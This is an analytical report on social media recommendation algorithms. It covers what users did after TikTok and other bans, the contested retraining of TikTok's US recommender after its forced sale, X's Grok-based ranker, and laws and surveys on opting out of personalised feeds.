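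Half a day without TikTok was long enough to show which apps people opened next, but too short to show whether they would take up a new hobby after a month. It also gave creators little time to move. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, which followed nearly 7,000 Americans who took up TikTok, gives a reason to expect that people would eventually spend some of their TikTok time off their phones. The new users spent less time on other social apps and games, but heavy users' total screen time still rose by 221 minutes a week, or about half an hour a day, so only part of their TikTok time had come from other apps. A ban might not reverse that increase, because people may have got used to spending the extra half hour on their phones.

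### India after TikTok

India's ban on TikTok is the longest test. The government blocked TikTok and other Chinese apps on security grounds in June 2020 and made the block on TikTok and 58 others permanent in January 2021, according to S&P Global. TikTok had about 200 million Indian users, by press estimates.

List compared India with a synthetic control, a weighted average of several countries chosen so that their use of Meta's apps had matched India's before the ban. Within two weeks, Indians were spending over 20 per cent more time on Facebook, while time in the control fell. Nine months after the ban, the changes were:

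| | India | Synthetic control |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | Up over 60% | No change |
| Time on Instagram | Up 150% | Up about 25% |

Instagram use in India was therefore about twice what would be expected from the control (2.5 / 1.25). The comparison accounts for the pandemic to the extent that it affected the other countries in the same way, but not for events specific to India, such as Instagram's launch of Reels, a close copy of TikTok, there just after the ban. The doubling reflects both the loss of TikTok and the launch of Reels.

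India's ban on TikTok helped YouTube's own short-video feature, Shorts, spread around the world. Instagram tested Reels in India in July 2020, and YouTube released an early version of Shorts there within months. TIME's *What Happened When India Banned TikTok* reports that the feature's success in India encouraged YouTube to extend it to dozens of other countries, where it had 1.5 billion monthly viewers by the summer of 2022.

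Indian start-ups also rushed out replacements, but had less success. In the first year, Indians posted about 6 million short videos a day on Reels and 2.5 million on the local app Moj, according to press estimates in The Star's *India's influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024). Instagram and YouTube already had a large audience in India and experience in recommending things to it. A government that bans a foreign recommender to promote a domestic one may end up helping other foreign ones instead.

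Some creators did very well after the move. TIME describes a comedian, Dushyant Kukreja, whose YouTube following grew from 40,000 to more than 6 million. It also describes Manjusha Martin, who had 770,000 followers on TikTok and went on to pass 2 million on YouTube. The Star found others who were still struggling four years later. Neither article can show how common each outcome was, since reporters look for striking stories and creators who gave up are hard to find. But viewers plainly recovered faster than many creators, because they could get a tolerable feed on Reels within days, while creators had to rebuild their followings from scratch.

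### Brazil, Nepal and Canada

Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X on 30 August 2024, after the company refused to block certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. About 20 million Brazilians lost access. The court lifted the suspension on 8 October, after X paid its fines and complied. Bluesky, a much smaller rival, reported more than two million new accounts within the first week or so. Because creating an account takes a minute, this figure is weak evidence of how much time people spent there or whether they stayed once X returned.

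In the Brazilian case, some people moved to Bluesky, where they could easily do without recommendation because it offers a chronological feed of followed accounts as well as recommended feeds. They had not asked for that, and many others presumably spent more time on Instagram.

Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms on 4 September 2025 because they had not registered with the authorities. They included Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, but TikTok had registered and stayed available. On 8 September, young people protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and at least 19 died when the police opened fire. The government withdrew the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

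Nepal's experience is strong evidence that people will resist a government order that cuts off their communication, but very weak evidence that they are attached to recommenders. The ban cut off messaging and calls in a country where many families have a relative working abroad. Switching the same apps to chronological feeds would have left both working. The protesters were also angry about corruption and about politicians' children showing off their wealth online, and the killings turned a protest into a revolt.

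In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers. Canadians could no longer see posts from news outlets or links to their articles. Local outlets, many of which had relied on Facebook to reach readers, lost most of their engagement on the two platforms.

Such a loss follows almost automatically from the block, so it does not measure how many readers an outlet lost altogether. Some people will have gone to its website directly, and others will have stopped reading local news. Early traffic estimates showed little change in how much Canadians used Facebook. Small-town newspapers depended on Facebook much more than it depended on them, since it had plenty of other things to recommend and they had no comparable platform to turn to.

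### How much of this was the recommender?

In all five countries, recommendation carried on somewhere:

| Case | What happened to the service | Where recommendation continued |
|---|---|---|
| India, from June 2020 | TikTok ended | Instagram, Facebook and YouTube |
| Canada, from August 2023 | Facebook and Instagram continued without news | The same feeds, with other content |
| Brazil, August to October 2024 | X stopped for under six weeks | Other large apps, and Bluesky for those who wanted it |
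| United States, January 2025 | TikTok stopped for about 14 hours | Facebook, Instagram and YouTube |
| Nepal, September 2025 | 26 platforms stopped for a few days | TikTok |

No government or company in these cases kept a service running for everybody and removed only its recommender. The findings on substitution therefore describe what people do when they lose one recommender and can easily get another. If all the large apps stopped recommending at once, people might watch television, search for videos themselves or sleep, but neither the Indian nor the American figures show in what proportions.

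Losing TikTok comes closest to losing only a recommender. A company executive estimated in the Meta case that users spend only about 1 per cent of their time watching videos in its Friends tab. But a ban also removes the videos themselves, which TikTok could still offer through a popularity list or a search box if only the recommender were switched off. Some users would stay for those, so a switch-off should send fewer people to Instagram than a ban does. A ban on Facebook or WhatsApp is much weaker evidence about switching off a recommender, because much of what people miss has nothing to do with ranking.

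The amount a single user would want for leaving an app is a rough upper limit on what losing its recommender would cost her. The average student wanted $55 to give up TikTok on her own for four weeks. She should want no more than that to keep the app with a poor feed, since she could always ignore the app. If a chronological or popularity feed kept half of the app's value for her, the change would cost her about $27.

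The same reasoning fails when everybody loses the recommender. The students who would pay to close TikTok wanted their classmates off it as well. If the company switched off the recommender but kept the app open, their classmates might go on using it, and the students might check the duller app as much as before for fear of missing something. But if the duller feed drove enough classmates away, the pressure to stay would go too. The outcome depends on how many leave at the start, and the students never had to put a price on TikTok without its recommender.

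## Case report: the forced replacement of TikTok's recommender in the United States

In 2024 the United States passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up the app's US business or see the app banned. The law also barred ByteDance from helping to run the recommender afterwards. A new company took over the US app in January 2026 and promised to retrain the recommender on American data. The deal was supposed to change who controlled the recommender while people kept using it, whereas India and Brazil had removed whole services. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) puts TikTok's US audience at 82 million people a day.

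It is still hard to establish how much of the recommender has changed, because the contract is secret and the software runs on private servers.

### The law and its delays

ByteDance gained much of its first American audience in 2017 by buying musical.ly, a short-video app with 80 million monthly US users, and used that audience to launch TikTok. In August 2020 Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the business. The Chinese government responded the same month by restricting exports of personalised recommendation algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *A TikTok deal, finally*. From then on, a sale that included the recommender needed the consent of both governments.

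*How to Make Sense of Trump's TikTok Deal* (Chander, 2026) sets out the terms of the law that President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. From 19 January 2025, app stores and hosting companies could no longer serve TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance had sold more than 80 per cent of the US business to investors from outside China and a few other countries. The sale also had to end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, which the law said included cooperation in operating a content recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

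After TikTok's brief shutdown that January, Trump postponed enforcement five times. The first four orders moved the date to 5 April, 19 June, 17 September and 16 December 2025, and the fifth delayed enforcement for 120 days from 25 September, to 23 January 2026. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law, called the delays illegal in a letter to the new company.

The fifth order, Trump's *Executive Order 14352* (2025), also approved the outline of a deal. Under the deal, a joint venture would operate the algorithms and code and make content moderation decisions. American "trusted security partners" would retrain and monitor every recommendation model that used American users' data.

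### What changed hands

The joint venture, TikTok USDS, began on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX hold 15 per cent each, and other investors hold 35.1 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit of 20 per cent. TikTok's global chief executive holds one of the board's seven seats.

The founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, promised that the venture would "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. Together with what the Congressional Research Service reports about the licence, it gives this division of the service:

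| Part of the service | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| US user data | The joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Training and updating the recommender | The joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Content moderation | The joint venture |
| Intellectual property in the recommender | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the venture |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | TikTok's global business, which belongs to ByteDance |
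| Links between the US app and TikTok elsewhere | TikTok's global business |

The announcement did not mention a licence. Two months earlier, the lawyers Keller, Chuck and Cummings (2025) had written in *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* that it was unclear whether the venture would own the algorithm or license it for a long period. A CNN report carried by KVIA says Chinese officials had suggested licensing as a way to win Beijing's approval for the deal. The arrangement resembles one that ByteDance had proposed years before, as Gordon (2026) notes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*.

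ByteDance kept a large part of the income too. *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Korea JoongAng Daily, cites unnamed sources who said the venture would receive a share of revenue in return for its technology and data services. This may help explain why Vice President JD Vance valued the US business at $14 billion, less than its reported 2023 revenue of $16 billion. Another group of investors, led by Frank McCourt, had reportedly valued it at $20 billion without the algorithm. So at least one bidder thought TikTok would be worth a great deal with a different recommender, but nobody has tested this.

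ByteDance's business still sells the ads that run in the venture's feed. Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* argues that this is almost certainly the operational relationship the law forbids. The think tank, which is hostile to Trump, also points out that the law relies on the president to certify the sale and gives almost no one standing to challenge him in court.

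TikTok's staff and their tools are harder to divide than its shares. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* says some US employees received notices that they would work for a ByteDance company, not the venture. Before the deal, Fortune (2024) had reported that much of the software TikTok's employees used ran on, or could be reached from, an internal network based largely in China. Moving a ranking model to Oracle's cloud does not replace these tools, so the venture has to do that separately.

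*Decoding the Legalese* (2026) compared TikTok's privacy policies of 2024 and 2026. The older policy allowed other companies in the group remote access to user data only "as needed", and the newer one dropped those words. The change gives users less to hold the company to, but a privacy policy doesn't show who has actually accessed the data. The venture says that ByteDance's staff and systems may not directly access data in the secured US environment.

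### Copying, retraining and rebuilding

"Replacing the algorithm" can mean several things, which remove different amounts of the old owner's influence. A recommender consists of code, including rules written by engineers, and the parameters its models learned in training. A new operator can copy both, keep the code but train new parameters, or replace both.

| What the new operator does | Code and rules | Parameters | What remains of the old owner's influence |
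|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model | Old | Old | Everything up to the date of the copy |
| Continues training the copy | Old | Adjusted | The rules, and traces in the parameters |
| Retrains from scratch | Old | New | The rules, and past selections in the data |
| Builds a new recommender | New | New | Past selections, if it trains on the old data |

In each case, the old owner regains influence if the new operator installs its later updates.

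An invented example, which is not an allegation against ByteDance, shows the difference. Suppose that a typical viewer has a 40 per cent chance of finishing a video about a certain protest. The old owner wants fewer people to see such videos and falsifies the training data so that the model predicts 20 per cent. A copy of the model would still predict 20 per cent. If the new operator continues training it on accurate data until 90 per cent of the error is gone, the prediction rises to 38 per cent. A model trained from scratch on accurate data should predict about 40 per cent.

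Suppose instead that the old owner wrote a rule that halves the score of such videos. A model retrained from scratch still predicts 40 per cent, and the rule still halves the score. Retraining cannot fix this because the rule is in the code, so somebody has to find it and remove it.

Finding such a rule could take years. Markey cites a 2024 court declaration by a Justice Department official, who put TikTok's code at two billion lines and reported Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, far more than people could read, so software would have to do most of the reviewing. The official also doubted that a review could distinguish code with a harmful purpose from ordinary commercial ranking. For example, a rule that demotes a type of video might be there to limit spam.

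New code from ByteDance makes the task harder. Markey imagines an urgent security update that also contains a harmful change to the ranking. The venture could install it at once and protect users from hackers, or examine it properly and leave them exposed in the meantime. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, also objects that ByteDance will keep control of the source code. How serious this is depends on whether ByteDance handed over a copy once or continues to supply and oversee the code, a term of the licence that nobody has published.

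Which models the venture retrains also matters. Markey asked separately about the systems for finding candidate videos, deciding whether they are eligible, classifying them and ranking them. If the venture retrained only the ranker, ByteDance's older models would still determine which videos it could rank.

The phrase "on U.S. user data" is also open to interpretation. American data would be plentiful, since the venture would collect 8.2 billion responses a day if each of the 82 million daily users watched 100 videos. But a model trained only on Americans' responses would have no data on how a Brazilian dance video had done in Brazil, and would have to treat it like a new upload. American feeds might then show more American videos, despite the venture's promise of a "global TikTok experience". If the venture trains on responses recorded before 2026, the new parameters will reflect which videos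 ByteDance's system selected.

"Retrain" may describe something that was already happening. ByteDance's engineers have described a recommender, sold to other companies, that learns continuously from new clicks. If TikTok's works the same way, it was already updating itself on American behaviour before the sale, and letting it continue would change little. Retraining from scratch would be a much larger step. Neither the order nor the announcement specifies which the venture must do.

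### Whether the retraining has happened

Official descriptions of the retraining have moved from the future tense to the past, with little public evidence that the work is finished. In January the venture announced that it would retrain the algorithm. On 6 March its general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, wrote to the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" it. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion dated 16 July, states in its summary that the venture "has revised" the algorithm. The body of the opinion relies on Tirol's letter for this, but the passage it quotes describes work in progress.

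The opinion is therefore weak evidence that the retraining is complete. Lawyers wrote it to answer a different question, whether a 2022 law allowed federal employees to have TikTok on their work phones. That law covers versions of TikTok that ByteDance, or a company it owns, develops or provides. The lawyers reasoned that attributing the current code to ByteDance would be inaccurate because the venture was revising the most important part of the software. But retraining changes a model's parameters and can leave the code unchanged. If the venture has only retrained a licensed design, ByteDance wrote most of the code that is running.

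The opinion is better evidence on ownership and control, the main questions the lawyers had to decide. ByteDance lacks the votes to change the venture's security rules, and outside experts are supposed to audit the venture's privacy and cybersecurity programme. Such an audit could confirm that the data are where the venture claims, but it would not necessarily examine why the feed ranks one video above another. The White House budget office later used the opinion to lift the ban on TikTok on government devices, according to *US lifts TikTok federal-device ban, highlighting platform's enduring US appeal* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

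Markey wrote on 29 May that the venture had published neither a timetable nor a progress report in its first four months. He asked for answers by 18 June on which models it would retrain, on what data and by when. Since then, neither an audit nor a company statement seems to have confirmed that a retrained recommender now serves American users. Kommersant, citing The Information, reports that TikTok is due to answer questions about Chinese influence over its algorithms at a congressional round table on 15 December. The venture's security chief was due to appear at a similar event in August, but the company pulled out.

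The documented changes are to ownership, where the data are stored and who has authority over moderation. The venture says that new parameters are coming or already in use. Nobody claims that the venture has built a new recommender, so according to the public record it has at most retrained a licensed design.

### The outage of January 2026

Within days of the takeover, users accused the new owners of censorship. Reason (2026) reported that some creators saw zero views on their posts, especially videos about immigration raids in Minneapolis. Others could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, supports Trump, and a California state senator said that TikTok was now "state-controlled media". The venture blamed the problems on a power cut at a US data centre.

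An outage and a biased recommender should leave different traces. An outage reduces views of everything, while censorship reduces views of political videos compared with the rest. One way to separate them is to calculate

relative change = (political views after / before) ÷ (other views after / before)

Suppose views of political videos fall from 100 to 40. If views of recipe videos also fall from 100 to 40, the relative change is 1, and political videos have declined only as much as recipe videos. If views of recipe videos fall only to 80, the relative change is 0.5, and political videos have lost half their views on top of the general decline.

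In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven colleagues compared the number of public posts containing words such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein" with the number containing "recipe" and "oscar". Little changed on 22 January, when the venture took over. On 25 January, from about 4 a.m. New York time, posts on every topic dropped almost to zero, and posts about the Minneapolis events recovered 24 hours later. Total views of both political and non-political videos also plunged, then began to rebound. A severe winter storm was cutting off power across the region where Oracle has three data centres, so the company's explanation is plausible.

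Guinaudeau and colleagues acknowledged that the venture could have hidden a small number of posts without affecting the totals, or suppressed posts against Trump while promoting posts in his favour, since both contain his name. The researchers could not see what appeared in anyone's For You feed, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) adds that they could not investigate the private messages.

The outage came three days after the venture announced that it would retrain the algorithm, so most or all of these views probably came from ByteDance's old model. The study tests whether the new owners interfered with the feed in their first week, but it cannot show how a retrained recommender performs or whether users like it less.

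*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) looked for bias in more detail. It recorded the hourly reach of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts on three disputed topics. The standard method in this field, which pools the data, found a difference between the two sides that chance would produce less than once in 10^140 tries. The paper's own analysis found no significant difference on any topic, and effects close to zero. The results can differ like this when researchers count many videos by one account, or many readings of one video, as independent evidence. One very popular account can then look like a bias towards its whole side.

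That audit compared two political sides, not an old recommender with a new one. It could easily miss a new model that favoured longer videos or showed less politics of every kind. The paper also mentions an allegation that TikTok favoured Republican-aligned content in 2024, when ByteDance was in charge, so even a clear lean today might have carried over from the old recommender.

Outsiders could better estimate the replacement's effect on feeds by setting up test accounts with identical viewing habits in the United States and Canada, then subtracting the change in the Canadian feeds from the change in the American ones. Meta's experts made a similar comparison of users' time during the 2025 shutdown. But researchers would need to know when the retrained model went live, and the venture has not announced a date. Test accounts also would not show any effect on how long real people watch, which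 only the company can measure.

### X's voluntary replacement

X replaced its recommender without the involvement of a court, a buyer or a foreign government. It swapped its older rules and models for a transformer based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, and kept the same owner, app and log of users' behaviour. TikTok's US business, by contrast, has a new majority owner but, as far as anyone can tell, still uses the old recommender design.

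A company that owns its recommender can make such a change much faster. X did not have to negotiate a licence, separate its staff and data from another company's, or get a government to approve the new model. An owner still faces ordinary engineering problems, but it can deal with them alone.

Outsiders also know far more about the result at X. Its published code shows which actions the model predicts, and users have noticed when X altered the penalty for posts that people are likely to dislike. Nobody outside TikTok can check whether a comparable penalty changed in January 2026. However, readers of X's code cannot confirm that its servers run exactly that version, and they cannot reproduce a real person's feed without X's data. The code also doesn't show whether people used X more or less after the change.

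The joint venture can restore ByteDance's old model only if its licence allows it, whereas X can bring back its old ranker without anyone's permission. If the licence ended, the venture might have to build its own recommender at short notice.

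## Laws and surveys: rights to switch recommendation off and how many people use them

Most laws on recommenders let each user turn off personalisation for their own account and leave the system with its owner, unlike the law that made ByteDance give up most of TikTok's American business. The European Union, China and Australia have such rules for adults, while California and New York restrict recommendation for minors. None of these laws requires a company to keep an old version of its recommender working. Few people seem to use the option to turn personalisation off.

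### What each law lets a user undo

Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain the main criteria their recommenders use. A platform that offers several ways of ordering items must also let users change their choice at any time, from the part of the app where the items appear. Small companies are exempt. Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which roughly means predicting someone's interests or behaviour from their personal data.

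A list of the most popular videos in Belgium would satisfy Article 38. Australia's government has promised instead that users who opt out will see posts from friends and people they follow, according to The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. That suits Facebook better than TikTok, where people depend less on the accounts they follow. The European rule lets each company design its own fallback, which could fit its service well or be a bad one.

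China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the company must stop it at once. Companies must also let users choose or delete the labels attached to them. A user labelled as a new parent, for example, could delete that label without changing the rest of the feed, though a model might soon infer the same interest from what they watch.

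Laws in California and New York instead turn personalised feeds off by default for under-18s. Platforms may not show them an "addictive feed", which broadly means one that selects items using information about the user or the user's device, unless a parent agrees. New York's law also bars a platform from making the rest of its service worse for a child because it is not allowed to show such a feed, a rare attempt to protect the quality of the fallback. New York's law will take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. In California, companies have so far had to act only when they know that a user is a minor, but from 2027 they must make a reasonable effort to find out.

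| Law | Whom it covers | Feed if nobody changes a setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Users of very large services | Personalised | The user |
| China, Article 17 | Users of services with algorithmic recommendation | Personalised | The user |
| Australia, 2026 | Social media users aged 16 and over | The government plans a prompt that asks users to choose | The user |
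| California and New York | Under-18s | Not personalised | A parent |

A bill from People Before Profit, a left-wing Irish party, would extend the American default to adults, but it is not law. *Explanatory Memorandum Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025* (2026) proposes that video-sharing platforms could use profiling for an adult only if that person had opted in and had alternatives to choose from. Users under 18, or of unknown age, could not have a recommender.

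### Australia's switch and its penalties

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law in November 2026. It requires companies such as X and TikTok to let users opt out of their algorithms (The Standard, *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech*), but gives them 12 months to prepare. Under the draft, this period would run from Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law (Mondaq, *Digital Duty Of Care*, 2026). There will therefore be no figures on how many Australians opt out until late 2027 at the earliest.

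The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), allowed the minister to require "user empowerment tools" through a legislative instrument, a regulation made under an Act, but did not itself require the switch. These powers were still under discussion in November, when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) appeared. If the final Act works the same way, a minister can decide where the switch goes and how long a choice lasts, and a later minister can drop the requirement without a new law.

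Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media* reports that the Australian government wants platforms to show a pop-up asking users whether they want an algorithmic feed or only posts from people and pages they follow. The government called this neither opt-in nor opt-out. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised people over 16 a "genuine and enduring choice", according to Cyber Daily's *Australia's proposed digital duty of care bill* (2026). The word "enduring" matters because some platforms in Europe do not keep the user's choice.

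Accounts of the maximum fine differ because Parliament raised it. The draft set it at 60,000 penalty units, which a general rule multiplies by five for companies, to 300,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's announcement, *My feed, My Way*, gives the total as A$109.2 million, or A$364 per unit, though the value of a unit rises over time. Under the law as passed, the maximum is A$109 million or 5 per cent of global turnover, whichever is greater, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* attributes the percentage to the Greens, who supported the government in the Senate.

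The percentage exceeds the fixed sum for any company with a turnover above about A$2.2 billion. On Meta's 2020 revenue of US$86 billion, it would be US$4.3 billion, roughly 55 times the fixed sum.

The draft also defined a recommender so broadly that the definition could cover the fallback. An online service had a "recommender feature" if it could select material using any information linked to a user's account and display it. The list of accounts someone follows is such information, so, read literally, the definition includes a chronological feed of those accounts. It excludes a feed based on a person's device rather than an account, even if that feed is highly personalised. Parliament amended the bill after September, and the minister's instrument could settle what "off" means. Without a clearer definition, companies and the regulator could argue about it for years.

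The draft would have stopped recommender features from operating at all on social media for under-16s, according to *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*, a summary by the law firm Lander & Rogers. Australia had already barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025, but their use of apps such as Instagram and TikTok was rising in August 2026, according to data cited by The Standard from Qustodio, which makes parental control software. Platforms will not turn the recommender off for under-16s they do not know they have.

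The draft also requires a company to write a risk assessment before it makes any change to its service that could create new risks. Turning off ranking could create them, because it also ends the demotion of harmful posts. A company that wants to be able to roll back a faulty model within minutes would therefore be wise to assess the old version in advance.

### How a switch can exist and still fail

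Platforms can technically comply with an opt-out law but give users little reason or opportunity to opt out. Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, reports that all the very large platforms in the EU have built alternative feeds, but none makes them the default. She works for Panoptykon, a Polish group that campaigns for tighter rules, but she also cites the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, which found most of these feeds hard to reach and poorly understood.

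The quality of a feed without profiling is harder for a court or regulator to judge than the position of a button or the number of taps needed to reach a setting. Szymielewicz describes the alternatives as chronological feeds or lists of trending topics, and says they tend to be irrelevant to the user or of very low quality. Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, came to a similar view of Snapchat's feed. No law defines how good a feed without profiling has to be. New York's rule against degrading the service comes closest, but it covers only children.

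The Dutch case *Bits of Freedom v. Meta* centred on a choice that resets. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram hid the feeds that don't use profiling and returned users to the recommended feed. On Instagram, people who found the alternative also lost direct access to functions such as private messages. Somebody who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to choose the other feed 3,650 times a year. If she forgot one time in ten, she would see the recommended feed about once a day.

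On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in preliminary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases. The matter was urgent because a national election was due at the end of the month. The court found that failing to keep a user's choice of feed is a dark pattern, a design that steers people away from what they want, and breaks the Digital Services Act. It gave Meta two weeks to make the alternative feed easy to reach for Dutch users and to preserve their choice when they close the app or move to another part of it.

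The penalty for failing to comply was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. At its 2020 rate of revenue, Meta earns the maximum in little more than half an hour, so the ruling probably mattered to it more as a precedent than as a cost. Meta said it would appeal. It argued that the European Commission and EU regulators should handle such questions, because rulings by national courts would threaten the single market.

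This has some merit, since Meta could end up with 27 versions of one button. But the Dutch case shows that a court can quickly deal with a narrow defect, and private groups may bring similar cases elsewhere. In Australia, users will be able to sue platforms directly for breaching their duty of care, according to de Guzman's *Big Tech Companies May Face Billion-Dollar Fines*.

### Changing the personalised feed itself

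The Commission has moved more slowly than the Dutch court but is asking for more. It opened its investigation of TikTok in early 2024. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender encouraged compulsive use and broke the Digital Services Act. It suggested that TikTok phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

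In November 2026 the Commission added preliminary findings on "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's For You feed shows more and more videos on subjects such as weight loss to people who have watched a few. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the Commission wants TikTok to make its controls easier to reach, give more weight to preferences users state explicitly, and stop relying on viewing time to choose videos. The Commission considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective.

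TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. Both sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can respond to both, and the Commission may then drop or change its objections, or impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue.

A change to the ranking formula would affect everybody who stays on the personalised feed, including the many people who never open a settings menu. It could also greatly weaken TikTok's recommender. Someone who watches 100 videos produces 100 viewing times but only five or six likes, shares or other active responses. Without viewing time, the recommender would have about a twentieth as many signals to learn from, and new users would wait much longer for a feed that suited them.

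Explicit preferences would be fewer but might be better evidence of what people want. Szymielewicz quotes the Knight-Georgetown Institute's comparison with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host fills it again, although the guest is trying to eat more healthily. Viewing time alone cannot show whether TikTok users resemble this guest, because someone can spend as long on a video they regret watching as on one they enjoy.

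### How many people opt out

Neither the large platforms nor the Commission appears to have published how many Europeans use the feeds that Article 38 requires. Szymielewicz writes that few people choose them and that many who do later switch back, but gives no numbers. The closest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which 24 per cent of participants already used X's chronological feed. The rate is probably lower on other platforms, because X puts its two feeds side by side. People who agree to take part in a study of feeds may also have unusual habits.

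A single percentage could be misleading even if a company did publish one. Suppose that 8 per cent of users try the alternative in its first year, 3 per cent have it on at the end of the year, and that 3 per cent use the app half as much as everyone else. The company could truthfully report 8 per cent, 3 per cent or, as a share of viewing time, about 1.5 per cent. A regulator would want all three figures, since a large gap between the first two suggests that the alternative disappoints people or that the setting does not stay on.

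Surveys suggest that more people want to opt out. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* cites Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, on a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries. One in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. In an Australian survey, almost half would do so. If the 6,000 respondents were chosen at random, chance would shift the first result by only about a percentage point, so the gap more likely comes from differences in the questions or the people surveyed. More people will say yes to "Would you like to see only posts from friends?" than to "Would you like to lose your recommendations?", even though both might describe the same setting.

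People can also support a law without wanting to use it themselves. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* mentions a September 2026 survey by the Australia Institute, a think tank, in which Australians overwhelmingly favoured tighter restrictions on large technology companies. A parent, for example, may support an opt-out for her teenager's sake but leave her own feed unchanged.

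### Why wishes and behaviour differ

Defaults explain part of the gap, because many people never change a setting. Suppose that of every 100 users, 20 want personalisation off, 30 want it on and 50 will accept either setting. Suppose too that everyone with a preference can find the switch, and that the other 50 split evenly if they have to choose.

| Design of the choice | Users without personalisation |
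|---|---|
| On unless the user turns it off | 20 |
| A screen that makes everyone choose | 45 |
| Off unless the user turns it on | 70 |

The same wishes produce three different opt-out rates, so the rate reflects the design as much as the users. The pop-up can also easily be designed to favour one option. If the button for the algorithmic feed is bright blue and offers "the best of your interests", more of the undecided 50 will press it.

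Not everyone who wants to switch will manage it. If half of the one in five who want to switch find the setting, and half of those still have it turned on a month later, the rate is 5 per cent. Under the same assumptions, it is about 12 per cent if the wish is as common as in the Australian survey. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor at Monash University in Australia, told The Straits Times that social media encourages an "inertia" that keeps people scrolling passively. Most of the experts the newspaper consulted would have preferred to make the algorithm opt-in, though they expected that to be more divisive and to provoke a fierce reaction from the companies.

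Inertia is only part of the explanation. Some people try the chronological feed and go back because they prefer recommendations. Harrison expects those who opt out to find the new feed quieter. A person may also sincerely say in a survey that she wants to spend less time on TikTok in general, yet still want a few minutes of entertainment when she opens the app at night.

Other people's choices also affect whether someone opts out. Many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would have paid for themselves and others to leave TikTok together, which an individual switch cannot provide. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that people like things as they are, and no evidence of how they would vote on switching recommendation off for everyone.

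Platforms have an incentive to read the figures differently. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which Szymielewicz quotes, warns that a company offering a poor alternative can claim that users prefer engagement-based ranking, and then has no reason to build anything better. A fair test would compare the company's recommender with the best fallback its engineers could make, and save each user's choice.

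### The companies' and the US government's objections

Most objections to Australia's law concern its rules on harmful content, not the switch for turning recommendation off. David Brat, the US ambassador, said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and fines based on global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech. He also complained that the law would burden American companies disproportionately. DIGI, an industry group, called the law too vague and objected to the regulator's power to use fake accounts to investigate platforms.

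These are serious objections to the parts of the law that make platforms responsible for what people post. They are much weaker against the opt-out, because a user who chooses a chronological feed does not remove anybody's post from the service. Albanese answered the charge of state control by saying the policy "is about giving people control". That is a good answer for the opt-out, but it does not address Brat's objection to the rest of the law. It would also be stronger if the Act set out the details, since the September draft let the minister specify the tools "by reference to any matter".

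American companies bear much of the burden because they own most of the large platforms. But the duty treats American and Chinese services alike, and it also covers TikTok, which in Australia still belongs to ByteDance. A fine of 5 per cent of worldwide turnover is severe for a breach in a country of fewer than 30 million people, but a company that earns tens of billions could treat a fixed fine of A$109 million as a cost of doing business.

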